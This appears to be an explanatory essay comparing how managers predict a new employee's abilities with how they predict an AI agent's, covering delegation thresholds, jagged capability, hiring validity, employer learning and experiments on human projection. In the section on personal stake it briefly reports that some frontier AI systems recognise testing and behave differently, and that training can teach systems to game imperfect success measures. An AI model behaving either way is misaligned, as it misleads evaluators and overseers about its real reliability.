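# Predicting where an AI system's abilities end, compared with a human worker's

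## What delegating a task requires one to know

To delegate a task is to give it to a person or an AI system, with or without checking the result. The person delegating has to predict whether the recipient will do the task well enough. Employers make this prediction about people from interviews, work samples, references and past performance, and personnel psychologists have measured how well each of these predicts. The comparable evidence about AI systems is far more recent, and much of it comes from tests that weren't designed for a particular job.

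Suppose a manager has forty supplier contracts in a shared folder and wants a table of their renewal dates and notice periods. She can give the job to an employee who started last week or to an AI agent the firm has just licensed.

She knows more about the employee than his file contains. He explained an indemnity clause sensibly in the interview, so she takes it for granted that he can also copy a date from a page and will ask when two clauses conflict, though nobody tested him on either. For the agent, she may have a vendor's benchmark scores and one impressive contract summary from a demonstration, but she can't draw the same inferences from that summary. The agent may extract forty dates without error, or it may miss an amendment at the back of contract 17 and enter the old date in the same format as the rest.

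### What changes hands, and who or what receives it

Writers on delegation differ over how much it transfers. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, include authority, responsibility and accountability. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegations that went wrong, includes only the authority to execute the task, and defines a failure as something the agent does that breaches the user's explicit or implicit expectations. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe workplaces where the AI system executes the task and a human worker remains responsible for it. This last account best fits the manager's case, because she is responsible if the agent puts a wrong notice period in the table. An error caused by ignoring an amendment would breach an implicit expectation, since she probably never wrote down that amendments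 count.

A person delegating a task needs to predict reliability, which is how consistently a worker or system succeeds on a stated kind of task under the conditions of actual use. The description of the task must specify the unit of work, such as a single contract or a whole table of contracts. A worker who gets 95% of single contracts right, with errors falling independently, produces a faultless table covering forty contracts only about 13% of the time. The capability boundary separates the tasks that a worker or system completes with the reliability they require from those it does not. A track record, meaning past results on real tasks, is one way to find that boundary, provided that the worker or system that produced the record will also do the next task.

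That proviso needs care with AI systems. Here, an AI agent means an AI model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a browser, files or code. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term has no widely accepted definition, and cites recent work that proposes a spectrum built from five components: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. The distinction between a model and a system is more useful to the manager. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than a hundred people from 13 countries contributed, defines a model as the program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components into something people can use. The firm has licensed a system, which consists of a model with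 particular instructions, tools and access to data. If the firm removes the tool that reads scanned pages, or directs the agent to a folder of last year's contracts, the manager is judging a different system, even if the model is the same one her colleague praised.

Small changes of this kind can matter a good deal. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks about the quality of its work. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the model's weights, the numbers set by training, had not changed, but the company had changed the product around them. On March 4 it lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how much work the model does before it answers, from high to medium. On April 16, by Anthropic's own account, it added an instruction to be less wordy to the system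 prompt, the text sent with every request. Together with other prompt changes, this made the code worse, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later. Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. A customer relying on Claude Code's good track record from February would have had little warning that it no longer applied.

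### The delegation threshold

How probable success must be depends on what an error costs. Let a success be worth 1, let an error that nobody catches cost *a* in the same units, and let not delegating be worth 0. If *p* is the probability of success, delegating is worth on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*a*.

This is at least 0 when *p*(1 + *a*) ≥ *a*, which gives the rule

delegate when *p* ≥ *a* / (1 + *a*).

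The right-hand side is the delegation threshold, the lowest probability of success at which delegating the task is worth the risk. Suppose that each correct entry in the contract table saves the manager $20 of her time. If a wrong date costs $20 to fix, *a* is 1. If it leads to a $380 late fee, *a* is 19, and if it lets an unwanted contract renew at a cost of $1,980, *a* is 99.

| Cost of an undetected error (*a*) | Delegation threshold | Average value per task at 95% success | Value of one percentage point of success |
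|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.90 | 0.02 |
| 19 | 95% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 99% | −4.00 | 1.00 |

A worker who is right 95% of the time is well worth hiring in the top row but would cause serious losses in the bottom one, so the capability boundary moves with the stakes even when the worker stays the same. The last column shows that the manager's prediction must also be more accurate when the stakes are higher. When errors do little damage, she can misjudge the probability of success by ten points with little effect. At *a* = 99, if she hires a worker who succeeds 98% of the time, believing the rate is 99%, she loses on average the value of one success on every contract.

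Medicine used this reasoning before AI agents existed. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected utility. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that doctors may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the formula in reverse, using a chosen threshold to set the penalty for mistakes on a test. The model is told to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.9 therefore corresponds to a penalty of 9 points.

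The simple formula treats success as all or nothing and gives the alternative a value of zero, but the manager could give the job to the new employee instead. If that is worth *v* on average, the agent has to beat it, and the threshold rises to (*a* + *v*)/(1 + *a*). With *a* at 19 and *v* at 0.5, it goes from 95% to 97.5%. The value of *a* also depends on whose loss one counts. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker who delegates and the employing institution can put different values on the same failure, so delegating can make sense for one and harm the other. *a* is also not a fixed property of the work. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern delegation. For example, an email is easy to discard as a draft but hard to undo once sent. Checking turns some undetected errors into detected ones, but it takes time. One Useful Thing's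 *Management as AI superpower* estimates that an expert needs about an hour to check a seven-hour office task.

### Why average ability does not settle the decision

The *p* in the formula is specific to the task being delegated. Most of the figures available for AI systems are averages over many tasks, so even when they are accurate, the manager may still not know *p* for that task.

Suppose an agent gets 95% of contracts right, and each correct contract gains the person delegating 1 while each undetected error loses her 19. By the rule, she should be indifferent between delegating and not. Now suppose that 80 of every 100 contracts are cleanly typed, and the agent gets 99% of them right. The other 20 are scans with handwritten amendments, and it gets 79% of those right. Delegating a typed contract gains her 0.80 on average, or 64 for all 80. Delegating a scanned one loses her 3.20 on average,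 which also comes to 64 for all 20. Delegating everything therefore gains her nothing, while delegating only the typed contracts gains her 64. She can get that 64 only if she can tell the two kinds apart and knows that the agent does worse on scans.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, builds a theory of adoption on this point, with a complication. He imagines a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans sag more. The average span is 5 metres, so an engineer who tolerates anything under 6 would pass the bridge. But a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span length, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres, which is above the engineer's limit. Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and makes the bridge safer everywhere, but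 the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. In the full model, the gaps between points of solid competence vary at random, and the gap around a randomly drawn task is on average twice as long as the average gap.

How far this applies to real benchmarks depends on how their makers choose the items. If a test were drawn at random from the manager's own folder, it would contain scanned contracts as often as she meets them, and the bridge effect would disappear, but she would still have only an average. For this reason, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that employers should care more about predictability than raw performance. They would rather deploy a weaker system whose failures follow identifiable features of the task than a stronger one that fails without a pattern.

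### The assumptions behind judging people

Managers seldom have success rates for single tasks for their human staff either. They assume, mostly without saying so, that adults share a base of ordinary abilities, that people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, that the person who did well last month is the same person doing the work today, and that people have some awareness of their own limits and a personal stake in how the work turns out. Each assumption can be tested, and each fails for some people some of the time. The question is how far each holds for AI systems.

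The contract example depends mostly on the shared base. Prunty and colleagues write that hiring concentrates on what distinguishes one candidate from another, because employers can presume the perception, reasoning and communication that nearly all adults have. They see no safe basis for presuming the same of AI systems, whose factual knowledge far exceeds any individual's but whose grasp of cluttered visual scenes can still be fragile. This pattern, in which strengths and weaknesses do not follow what people find easy or hard, is called jagged capability. Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and a 2023 experiment with management consultants made "jagged frontier" a common expression.

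*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran 54 language models through text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. Asked to repeat nine digits in order, the models got 75% of the lists right and people 33%. Asked to reverse three digits, the models got 61% right and people 96%. Few people would think to check whether a person who could repeat nine digits could also reverse three. However, the digits stayed visible to the models, so the test did not measure memory as it does in people. Every model was also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, so the leading closed models were not tested. Among the nine largest models, the drop from forward to backward lists was much closer to the human one. The result shows that models can beat people at a task people find hard and do worse than them at one people find easy, but it is poor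 evidence about where a leading agent's weak spots lie.

The assumption that abilities go together has some support. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* calls this one of the most replicated findings in psychology. AI models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

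But these correlations across models show only that a model which beats its rivals at one thing usually beats them at others. That helps with choosing a model, and much less with choosing its tasks. If every model on the market scored between 80% and 95% on contract law and between 30% and 45% on scanned tables, with the models in the same order both times, the rank correlation would be perfect. Yet a manager who used the law scores to judge how well the models read tables would be wrong about all of them. Among people, the shared base makes that mistake less likely. Finer groupings may not help either. When Hou and colleagues sorted their tests by the human ability each came from, such as working memory, the groups predicted the scores of unfamiliar model families no more reliably than random groups did.

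A track record is useful only if the worker or system it describes stays largely the same. Employees change as they learn or tire, but colleagues can usually see it happening. The supplier of an AI system can replace part of it overnight under the same product name, as the Claude Code episode showed, so an earlier record may describe a system that no longer exists. For this reason, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for evaluators to record the system version, the environment and the success criteria along with the result.

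A manager can delegate with less knowledge when an employee is aware of his own limits, because an employee who is out of his depth will often stop and ask. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that this self-monitoring lets people recover from errors that would otherwise compound, even where a machine is better at each separate step, and that it appeared to be missing when Claude Code played a chess endgame. Hou and colleagues found that models were more overconfident than people on a two-choice quiz. The models were right 66% of the time and stated an average confidence of 86%, while people were right 72% of the time and stated 79%. The models' stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, although the probabilities the models assigned internally to the two options did so about as well as people's reports. The shortfall in stated confidence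 was smaller and statistically uncertain among the largest models, so a manager may be able to count on some systems, but not others, to signal when they are likely to be wrong.

Of the five, a personal stake is the hardest to carry over from employees to AI systems. An employee wants to keep his job, which gives him a reason to take care and, when something has gone wrong, a reason to keep quiet about it. Economists call it the principal–agent problem when the person doing the work has different aims from the person who assigned it. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda of this sort. They expect trouble to come instead from training, in which a system can learn to score well on an imperfect measure of success in ways its designers never wanted. Employers know that a new employee on probation works harder while the boss is watching, and they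 allow for it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that some frontier AI systems also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Evaluators cannot assume that their behaviour will differ in the way people's does.

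## How well employers predict what a person can do

The employee who started last week got his job partly because he explained an indemnity clause well in an interview. Personnel psychologists have long compared such impressions with how well people later did the job. They measure validity, the correlation between candidates' scores at selection and their later job performance, which most studies take from supervisors' ratings. A validity of 0 means the score doesn't help predict who will do better, and a validity of 1 means it predicts performance exactly.

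For two decades the field took many of its figures from a summary that the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. Work samples, which are tests made of tasks from the job itself, had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.54. Evaluators now give AI systems such tests too. Tests of general mental ability, the kind of reasoning that IQ tests measure, tied for second with structured interviews at 0.51. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale.

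*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2022) argued that most of these figures were too high. A sequel, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), updated two of the new estimates and explained what they mean for hiring.

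### Why the old estimates were too high

Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies, normally adjust the raw correlation upwards twice. One adjustment allows for error in the ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate only moderately, at about 0.60, so meta-analysts divide the raw correlation by the square root of 0.60, which raises it by 29%. The result estimates how well the test would predict performance measured without error.

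The other adjustment is for range restriction. A firm that hires only high scorers never finds out how the low scorers would have done. The scores of the people it hires lie close together, so differences in their performance depend more on other things, and the correlation between score and performance shrinks. If a firm hires the top-scoring half of its applicants, their scores spread only 0.6 times as widely as those of all applicants. The standard correction estimates the validity among all applicants by multiplying the observed correlation by up to 1/0.6, or 1.67.

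A large correction for range restriction is reasonable if the firm hired people on the test, but in about 80% of validity studies it did not. Researchers instead tested existing employees, whom the firm had chosen in some other way. Such employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the test correlates with whatever got them hired. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if this correlation is 0.5 and the firm hired the top 30% of applicants, employees' scores still spread 0.90 times as widely as applicants' scores, so the correction should raise the test's measured validity by only about a tenth. Earlier meta-analysts had measured the restriction in the few studies that tested applicants, where it was large, and applied it to all the others.

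The correction for range restriction accounted for much of the 1998 estimate for mental ability. The average raw correlation in the underlying studies was 0.28. Allowing for error in the ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. The second correction assumed that applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely as employees' scores. In studies of this design, that could happen only if the firms had originally hired on something that correlated at 0.80 or more with the test. In 264 later studies from the same testing programme, the ratio was 1.06. Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction for range restriction, added the newer studies and two European meta-analyses, and estimated the correlation at 0.31.

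The figure soon fell again. The 2023 paper reports a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, in which Griebe and colleagues found a raw correlation of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.23. The data behind the 1998 estimate were at least fifty years old and came largely from manufacturing. Griebe and colleagues suggest that supervisors now also judge people on teamwork and helpfulness, which depend less on reasoning ability.

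Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) dispute the revision in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, arguing that a lack of data on range restriction does not mean there was none. They cite evidence that scores on ability tests spread about 0.7 times as widely among employees as among applicants, compared with about 0.9 times for personality tests, so a blanket decision not to correct is most doubtful for ability tests. They also point to large meta-analyses from the 1980s in which studies of applicants and of employees gave similar raw validities, which is hard to reconcile with the view that range restriction is severe in one kind of study and trivial in the other. They would rather estimate the applicants' spread from national test norms, adjusted downwards.

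Sackett and colleagues grant that range restriction can matter among current employees if the firm hired a tenth of applicants or fewer using something very like the new test. But they find it implausible that the average study was like that. The dispute therefore depends on how firms originally chose the people in these studies, and the studies seldom contain enough information to settle it.

The answer makes only a modest difference to someone deciding what to delegate, because even the old correlation of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. Applying the standard correction with the critics' ratio of 0.7 would raise the newer correlation from 0.31 to about 0.42.

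### What a good score leaves open

The square of a validity is the share of the variation in performance that the score accounts for. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the validity also determines how often the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates would be the better worker, where 50% is no better than chance. Validity varies between studies, so the last column gives the value it should exceed in nine settings out of ten.

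| Evidence | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Variation explained | Better scorer is better worker | Nine settings in ten exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 18% | 64% | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 16% | 63% | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 11% | 61% | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 10% | 60% | 0.13 |
| The same, studies since 2000 | – | 0.23 | 5% | 57% | – |
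| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 4% | 56% | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52% | −0.07 |

The structured interview, the best single method of predicting job performance, leaves 82% of the variation unexplained. People with identical interview scores would still differ in performance about 91% as widely as applicants in general. Many managers rely on an ordinary conversation with the candidate, which predicts performance little better than chance. Knowing how many years someone has worked adds almost nothing to the prediction, though it measures time worked rather than results. Asking candidates about their own abilities doesn't solve the problem either, because people judge themselves imperfectly.

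Combining methods improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues combined a structured interview, an ability test, a biographical questionnaire, an integrity test, a conscientiousness scale and a test of judgment in described work situations. Together these had a validity of 0.61, compared with 0.66 on the older figures. A validity of 0.61 explains 37% of the variation in job performance, and the higher scorer of two people would be the better worker about 71% of the time. Leaving out the ability test lowers validity by only 0.05 on the new figures, compared with 0.20 on the older ones.

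Validity also varies widely between settings. Structured interviews have a mean validity of 0.42, but the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. At the bottom of that range, a structured interview predicts performance no better than the average unstructured one. Sackett and colleagues offer several reasons. Interviews described as structured can be very different, and some firms put more care into design and training. At assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates do simulated exercises, ratings predicted performance better when the assessors included both psychologists and managers. Studies also define good performance differently, often without giving much detail. An employer who cares more about avoiding a bad hire than finding a brilliant one might therefore prefer a biographical questionnaire scored using data on how earlier employees performed. Its average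 validity is slightly lower, at 0.38, but it exceeds 0.26 in nine settings out of ten.

A delegation threshold requires a probability of success, and none of these numbers is one. To convert them into one, we also need to know what share of applicants could do the job. Suppose half of the applicants would be satisfactory and the firm hires the top-scoring 20%. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 74% of the new employees would be satisfactory if the firm used a structured interview of average validity, and about 61% if it used an unstructured one.

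The manager with the supplier contracts needed 95% accuracy once an undetected error cost nineteen times what a correct entry saved. The two percentages measure different things, because a satisfactory employee may get nearly every date right and an unsatisfactory one may fail for reasons unrelated to dates. Still, if hiring evidence leaves a firm wrong about one new employee in four, it can't be what makes it safe to delegate high-stakes work to people. Firms rely on checking new employees' early work and gradually giving them more responsibility, much as hospitals do with trainee doctors.

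### Samples of the work and signs of ability

The methods near the top of the table deal with the particular job, while measures of general ability and personality mostly come lower, a pattern that held after the numbers were revised. Psychologists describe this as the difference between samples and signs. Having candidates draft a reply to an angry supplier samples the work, while a high score on a reasoning test is a sign of an ability that should help with it. A structured interview can come close to a sample if the interviewer asks what the candidate did the last time a supplier missed a deadline.

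Sackett and colleagues raised the estimated validity of assessment centres from 0.29 to 0.33 by allowing for the lower reliability of ratings in managerial jobs. After this change, the five best predictors were all specific to the job: structured interviews, job knowledge tests, the biographical questionnaires described above, work samples and assessment centres.

General measures are still useful for choosing among people who have never done the work and will learn it after they start, since a work sample can't help there. Ability tests have long predicted success in training well, although nobody has yet rechecked that finding for the errors in range restriction. They are also cheaper and quicker to give to a thousand applicants than a good interview.

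Work samples have a weakness too, because people tend to try hard when they know someone is watching. In Project A, a large US Army research programme of the 1980s, soldiers carried out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step on a list. Sackett and colleagues use these tests as an example of maximum performance, the level a person reaches with full effort over a short time. Typical performance, over months of ordinary days, depends on effort as well as skill, and is closer to the kind of reliability that matters for delegation. If the new employee extracts ten dates perfectly in a test, the manager knows that he can do it, but she knows less about how carefully he will read the thirty-eighth contract on a Friday afternoon.

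### How fast a first impression gives way

Once an employee starts work, her manager can replace a first impression of her with evidence from her results. *Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning* (Ablay and Lange, 2022) sets out a model that economists use to estimate how long this takes across a labour market.

In the model, each worker has a fixed level of ability that employers cannot see. They begin with a guess based on schooling. Each year the worker's output gives them a reading of the true level, blurred by luck. The best estimate at any time is a weighted average of the original guess and the mean of the readings so far. After *t* years, the weight left on the original guess is

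(1 − *k*) / (1 + (*t* − 1)*k*).

Here *k* measures how informative one year of output is about a worker's ability. It is the variance of the ability that employers cannot see, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of luck. If luck played no part, *k* would be 1 and a single year would reveal the worker's ability exactly. As luck accounts for more of the output, *k* falls towards 0 and employers revise their first guess less.

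If *k* = 0.25, luck has three times the variance of hidden ability. The weight on the employer's first guess is then 0.75/1 = 0.75 after one year, 0.75/1.25 = 0.60 after two and 0.75/1.5 = 0.50 after three. If he expects new recruits to produce 100 units a month when they can produce only 80, then on average he will expect 95 after a year, 90 after three years and 85 after nine. His estimate improves more slowly over time because each new reading is averaged with more earlier ones. The weight on the first guess takes 27 years to fall to a tenth.

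After three years the average squared error has halved, but this is also a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the readings introduce errors of their own. The typical size of the employer's mistake about a worker has fallen by only 29%.

To estimate *k*, researchers need a measure of ability that employers did not have. A long-running US survey provides one, because its participants took a military aptitude test for the survey. If employers learn about workers' ability over time, pay should depend more on the test score and less on schooling as careers go on. That happened among Americans born between 1957 and 1964. At the start of their careers, a higher score made almost no difference to pay among people with the same schooling. The score mattered more with every year of experience, while the extra pay for a year of schooling roughly halved. Fitting the formula to these changes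 gives a *k* of about 0.25.

The results for other groups are quite different. The table shows how many years it takes to halve the initial error, depending on whether researchers estimate *k* from the changing effect of test scores or of schooling.

| Workers | From test scores | From schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Americans born 1957–64 | 3.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Americans born 1980–84 | 7.8 years | 15.5 years |
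| Norwegian men born 1950–80 | 6.9 years | 1.1 years |

The model has one speed of learning for each group, so the two columns should agree. They do for the older Americans, but they differ by a factor of two for the younger Americans and by a factor of six for the Norwegians. Ablay and Lange read the US figures as a sign that employers learned more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1980s. The mismatch between the columns suggests that the model may also fit the later data less well, and that three years is not a reliable constant for planning.

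From 1960 to 1975, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with neighbouring districts making the change at different times. Employers in large towns probably did not know which young men from outlying villages had stayed in school only because the law required it, so they would have taken the extra schooling as a sign of ability. For these men, the pay premium for an extra year of school started at roughly 20% and fell towards 6%, and half the initial error disappeared in about ten months. In the larger central communities, where employers plausibly knew about the reform, the premium stayed much the same throughout men's careers. This difference is what one would expect if employers were correcting a mistaken inference, though that depends on a judgment about what they knew.

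All these estimates come from pay, which is an indirect guide to what a manager believes. The model assumes that workers earn exactly what employers expect them to produce, and that rival employers all know the same things. Suppose a manager sees within a month that her new analyst is exceptional, but no competitor does. She has little reason to raise his salary, so her learning will look slow in the wage data even though it was fast. A fixed pay scale would have the same effect. Employers can also appear to be learning when they aren't. The model assumes that experience adds the same amount to everyone's productivity, but if people with high test scores gain more from experience, their pay will rise faster even though no employer has changed his mind about anyone. The data support a more modest claim, that pay comes to reflect abilities employers could not see at the start, and that this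 often takes years.

A manager who checks individual pieces of work can do better. In the formula, *t* counts readings, which are yearly only because wage data are. She could get forty readings in a week by checking forty contracts. But the formula assumes that the ability stays fixed while she measures it. After a change like those to Claude Code, the more old readings she had averaged, the more slowly new results would shift her estimate.

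### When good performance leads to a different job

A long and accurate track record can still mislead if the next task is of a different kind. Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull satirized this in 1969 with the Peter Principle, which says that employees are promoted until they reach a job they can't do. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested it on sales staff, whose performance is unusually easy to measure both before and after promotion. Their data covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms from 2005 to 2011, and 1,553 of those workers became managers.

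The researchers measured a manager's quality by how much more the same salespeople sold under that manager than under others, after adjusting for the firm's good and bad months. This avoids rating a manager highly merely for inheriting a strong team.

Firms favoured their best salespeople for promotion. A worker with twice the sales of a colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in any month. Yet among those who became managers, a doubling of earlier sales predicted a 6.1% fall in each subordinate's sales. An earlier draft, based on 214 firms, put the fall at 7.5%. That figure is more widely quoted, partly because of *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the draft. The published estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12% to no change. Among managers who took over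 a team they had not worked in, the relationship was slightly stronger and the statistical evidence for it was better.

This negative correlation could arise even if firms chose well. A firm might promote weak sellers only when they showed exceptional promise as managers, so those it promoted would do well without being typical of weak sellers. Benson and colleagues therefore focused on borderline cases, people who were promoted because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. If firms were trying only to pick the best managers, these people should have managed about equally well whatever their earlier sales. Instead, managers from the top third of sellers did worst, those from the middle third did better, and those from the bottom third did best, a pattern that would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.004).

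Benson and colleagues also estimated, under stronger statistical assumptions, that subordinates would have sold about 30% more if firms had always promoted the team member with the most managerial promise. Promoting a team member at random would have worked slightly better than the firms' actual choices.

Benson and colleagues favour the explanation that firms may know a top seller will make a mediocre manager, but promote her anyway to keep everyone else trying to sell more. These results could also mean that firms mistake skill at selling for skill at managing. Three findings fit the first explanation. Firms gave less weight to sales where managers ran larger teams, so that a poor manager did more damage. Doubling the average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Firms that paid a larger share of earnings in commission, and so had another way to motivate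 people, also gave sales less weight. And workers who saw a teammate with lower sales promoted over them were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later than similar workers who had not outsold the person promoted.

The departures are the most persuasive of the three, because they show that passing over the best seller harms the firm. But all of this evidence is indirect, since nobody measured how much harder people worked because promotion depended on sales. Extra effort alone would justify the policy only if it made up for something like a 30% loss in subordinates' sales. Firms also gave their former star sellers slightly larger teams than they gave other new managers, which is odd if they had knowingly accepted weaker management in exchange for motivation. Both explanations are probably true of some firms, but we can't tell from promotion records what the people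 making the decisions believed.

On either reading, success at selling was a poor guide to success at managing. Working with colleagues, a part of the old job that resembled the new one, may have been a better guide. Salespeople who had shared credit with more colleagues tended to become better managers than those who had always worked alone, but firms were more likely to promote those who had worked alone. This finding is tentative because it lost statistical significance in the comparison of borderline cases.

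The incentive argument doesn't seem to apply to the agent that reads supplier contracts. If the firm has it negotiate renewals because it extracts renewal dates well, no other agent will work harder in the hope of the same reward. The firm gains only if the agent can negotiate, and the best way to find out would be to try it on some negotiations.

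## Laboratory experiments on how people judge an AI system's abilities

Researchers have tested whether people judge an AI system's abilities the way they judge a human worker's, and whether doing so leads them to delegate the wrong tasks. A manager who sees a new employee miscopy a clearly typed renewal date will start to doubt the rest of his work, but she will be less concerned if he misreads a clause that two lawyers have argued over. This is usually a sound way to judge people, since anyone who fails at what nearly everybody can do probably struggles with harder tasks too.

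### Why an easy mistake counts for more

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of reasoning the ability model. In this model, each worker has one level of ability within a field, each task has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Designers of standardized tests use models of this kind to turn pupils' answers into scores.

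Some results are more informative than others. Suppose the manager thinks her employee is equally likely to be a strong or a weak clerk, and that strong and weak clerks have the success rates below. She can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that he is strong after seeing one result.

| Result | Chance for a strong clerk | Chance for a weak clerk | Probability that he is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
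| Succeeds at an easy task | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Fails an easy task | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Succeeds at a hard task | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Fails a hard task | 40% | 80% | 33% |

Failing the easy task does him far more damage than failing the hard one, while succeeding at it tells her almost nothing.

To use the table, the manager must know which tasks are easy for the worker in question. With an AI system she may not know, and may fall back on what people find easy. Human projection means expecting an AI system to find easy what people find easy, and hard what people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person attributes to a task, when an AI system does it, as

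λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI system).

At λ = 0 there is no projection, and at λ = 1 the person relies on human difficulty alone. The formula follows from assuming that she starts with human difficulty as her best guess and then gets noisy evidence about the system. λ is then the variance of the noise divided by the sum of the noise variance and the variance of her initial uncertainty. If the noise has three times the variance of her initial uncertainty, λ is 0.75. On this account, a careful reasoner who knows little about a system should project a lot, and she will be wrong wherever human difficulty is a poor guide to difficulty for the system.

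### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to 414 mathematics problems

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict whether an AI system would succeed. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international schools test, ranging from fourth grade to the end of high school. On average, about 41 adults recruited online attempted each problem, and the share who got it wrong served as the measure of its difficulty. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered each problem once. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Its results did not correlate with how hard people found the problems, and it failed about a fifth of them at every level of difficulty.

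In the main experiment, 222 participants predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person and 911 predicted ChatGPT's. Neither group heard about the other. Each participant solved ten problems and, for each, gave the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered it correctly, with a small bonus for accuracy.

The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual success rate. But participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, when its actual success rate hardly varied with difficulty. Their predictions for people fell from about 85% to 30%. Someone who delegated based on these predictions would have trusted ChatGPT too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

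A ten-point increase in difficulty lowered predictions by between six and seven points for people and by about three for ChatGPT. The slope for ChatGPT may be gentler because participants only partly projected human difficulty onto it, or because they thought it was better at mathematics. The ability model predicts a gentler slope for anyone believed to be very able. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of other people's mathematics, the slope for people was almost the same as for ChatGPT. The slopes alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether the projection was weaker for ChatGPT, or by how much.

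The researchers then showed each participant one result on a different problem and asked for a new prediction. As the ability model implies, a success on a hard problem raised expectations more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy problem lowered them more than a failure on a hard one. Based on the fitted slopes and the average difficulty of the problems shown, a hard success raised predictions for ChatGPT about 13 points more than an easy one, and an easy failure lowered them about 5 points more than a hard one. In this setting, hard successes therefore distorted judgments of the AI more than easy failures did. For people, the two differences were about 16 and 11 points.

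Whether such beliefs are mistaken depends on the system and the tasks. In tests built from real work, AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so some projection would improve predictions there. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A person who ignored human difficulty and learned how well the system does each kind of task separately would avoid the error, but she would need a track record for each kind and might put off using a helpful system for a long time while she built them.

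### Choosing who does which problems

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why the mistake may persist even after many results. They call a delegation decision stable if it is the best choice given the manager's belief about the AI's ability, and that belief is the one that best fits the results the decision produces.

Suppose she fully projects human difficulty and gives the AI only the hard tasks. If it does better than people, she infers that it has more ability overall and gives it the easy tasks too. If it does worse, she takes the hard tasks back. Splitting the work is therefore never stable, even when it is the most profitable choice. Using the AI for nothing is always stable, because she then sees no results that could contradict her pessimism. Using it for everything can also be stable, even when the AI is worse than people at the easy tasks. She estimates a single level of ability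 from all its results, and a large lead on the hard tasks may keep that estimate above the human level.

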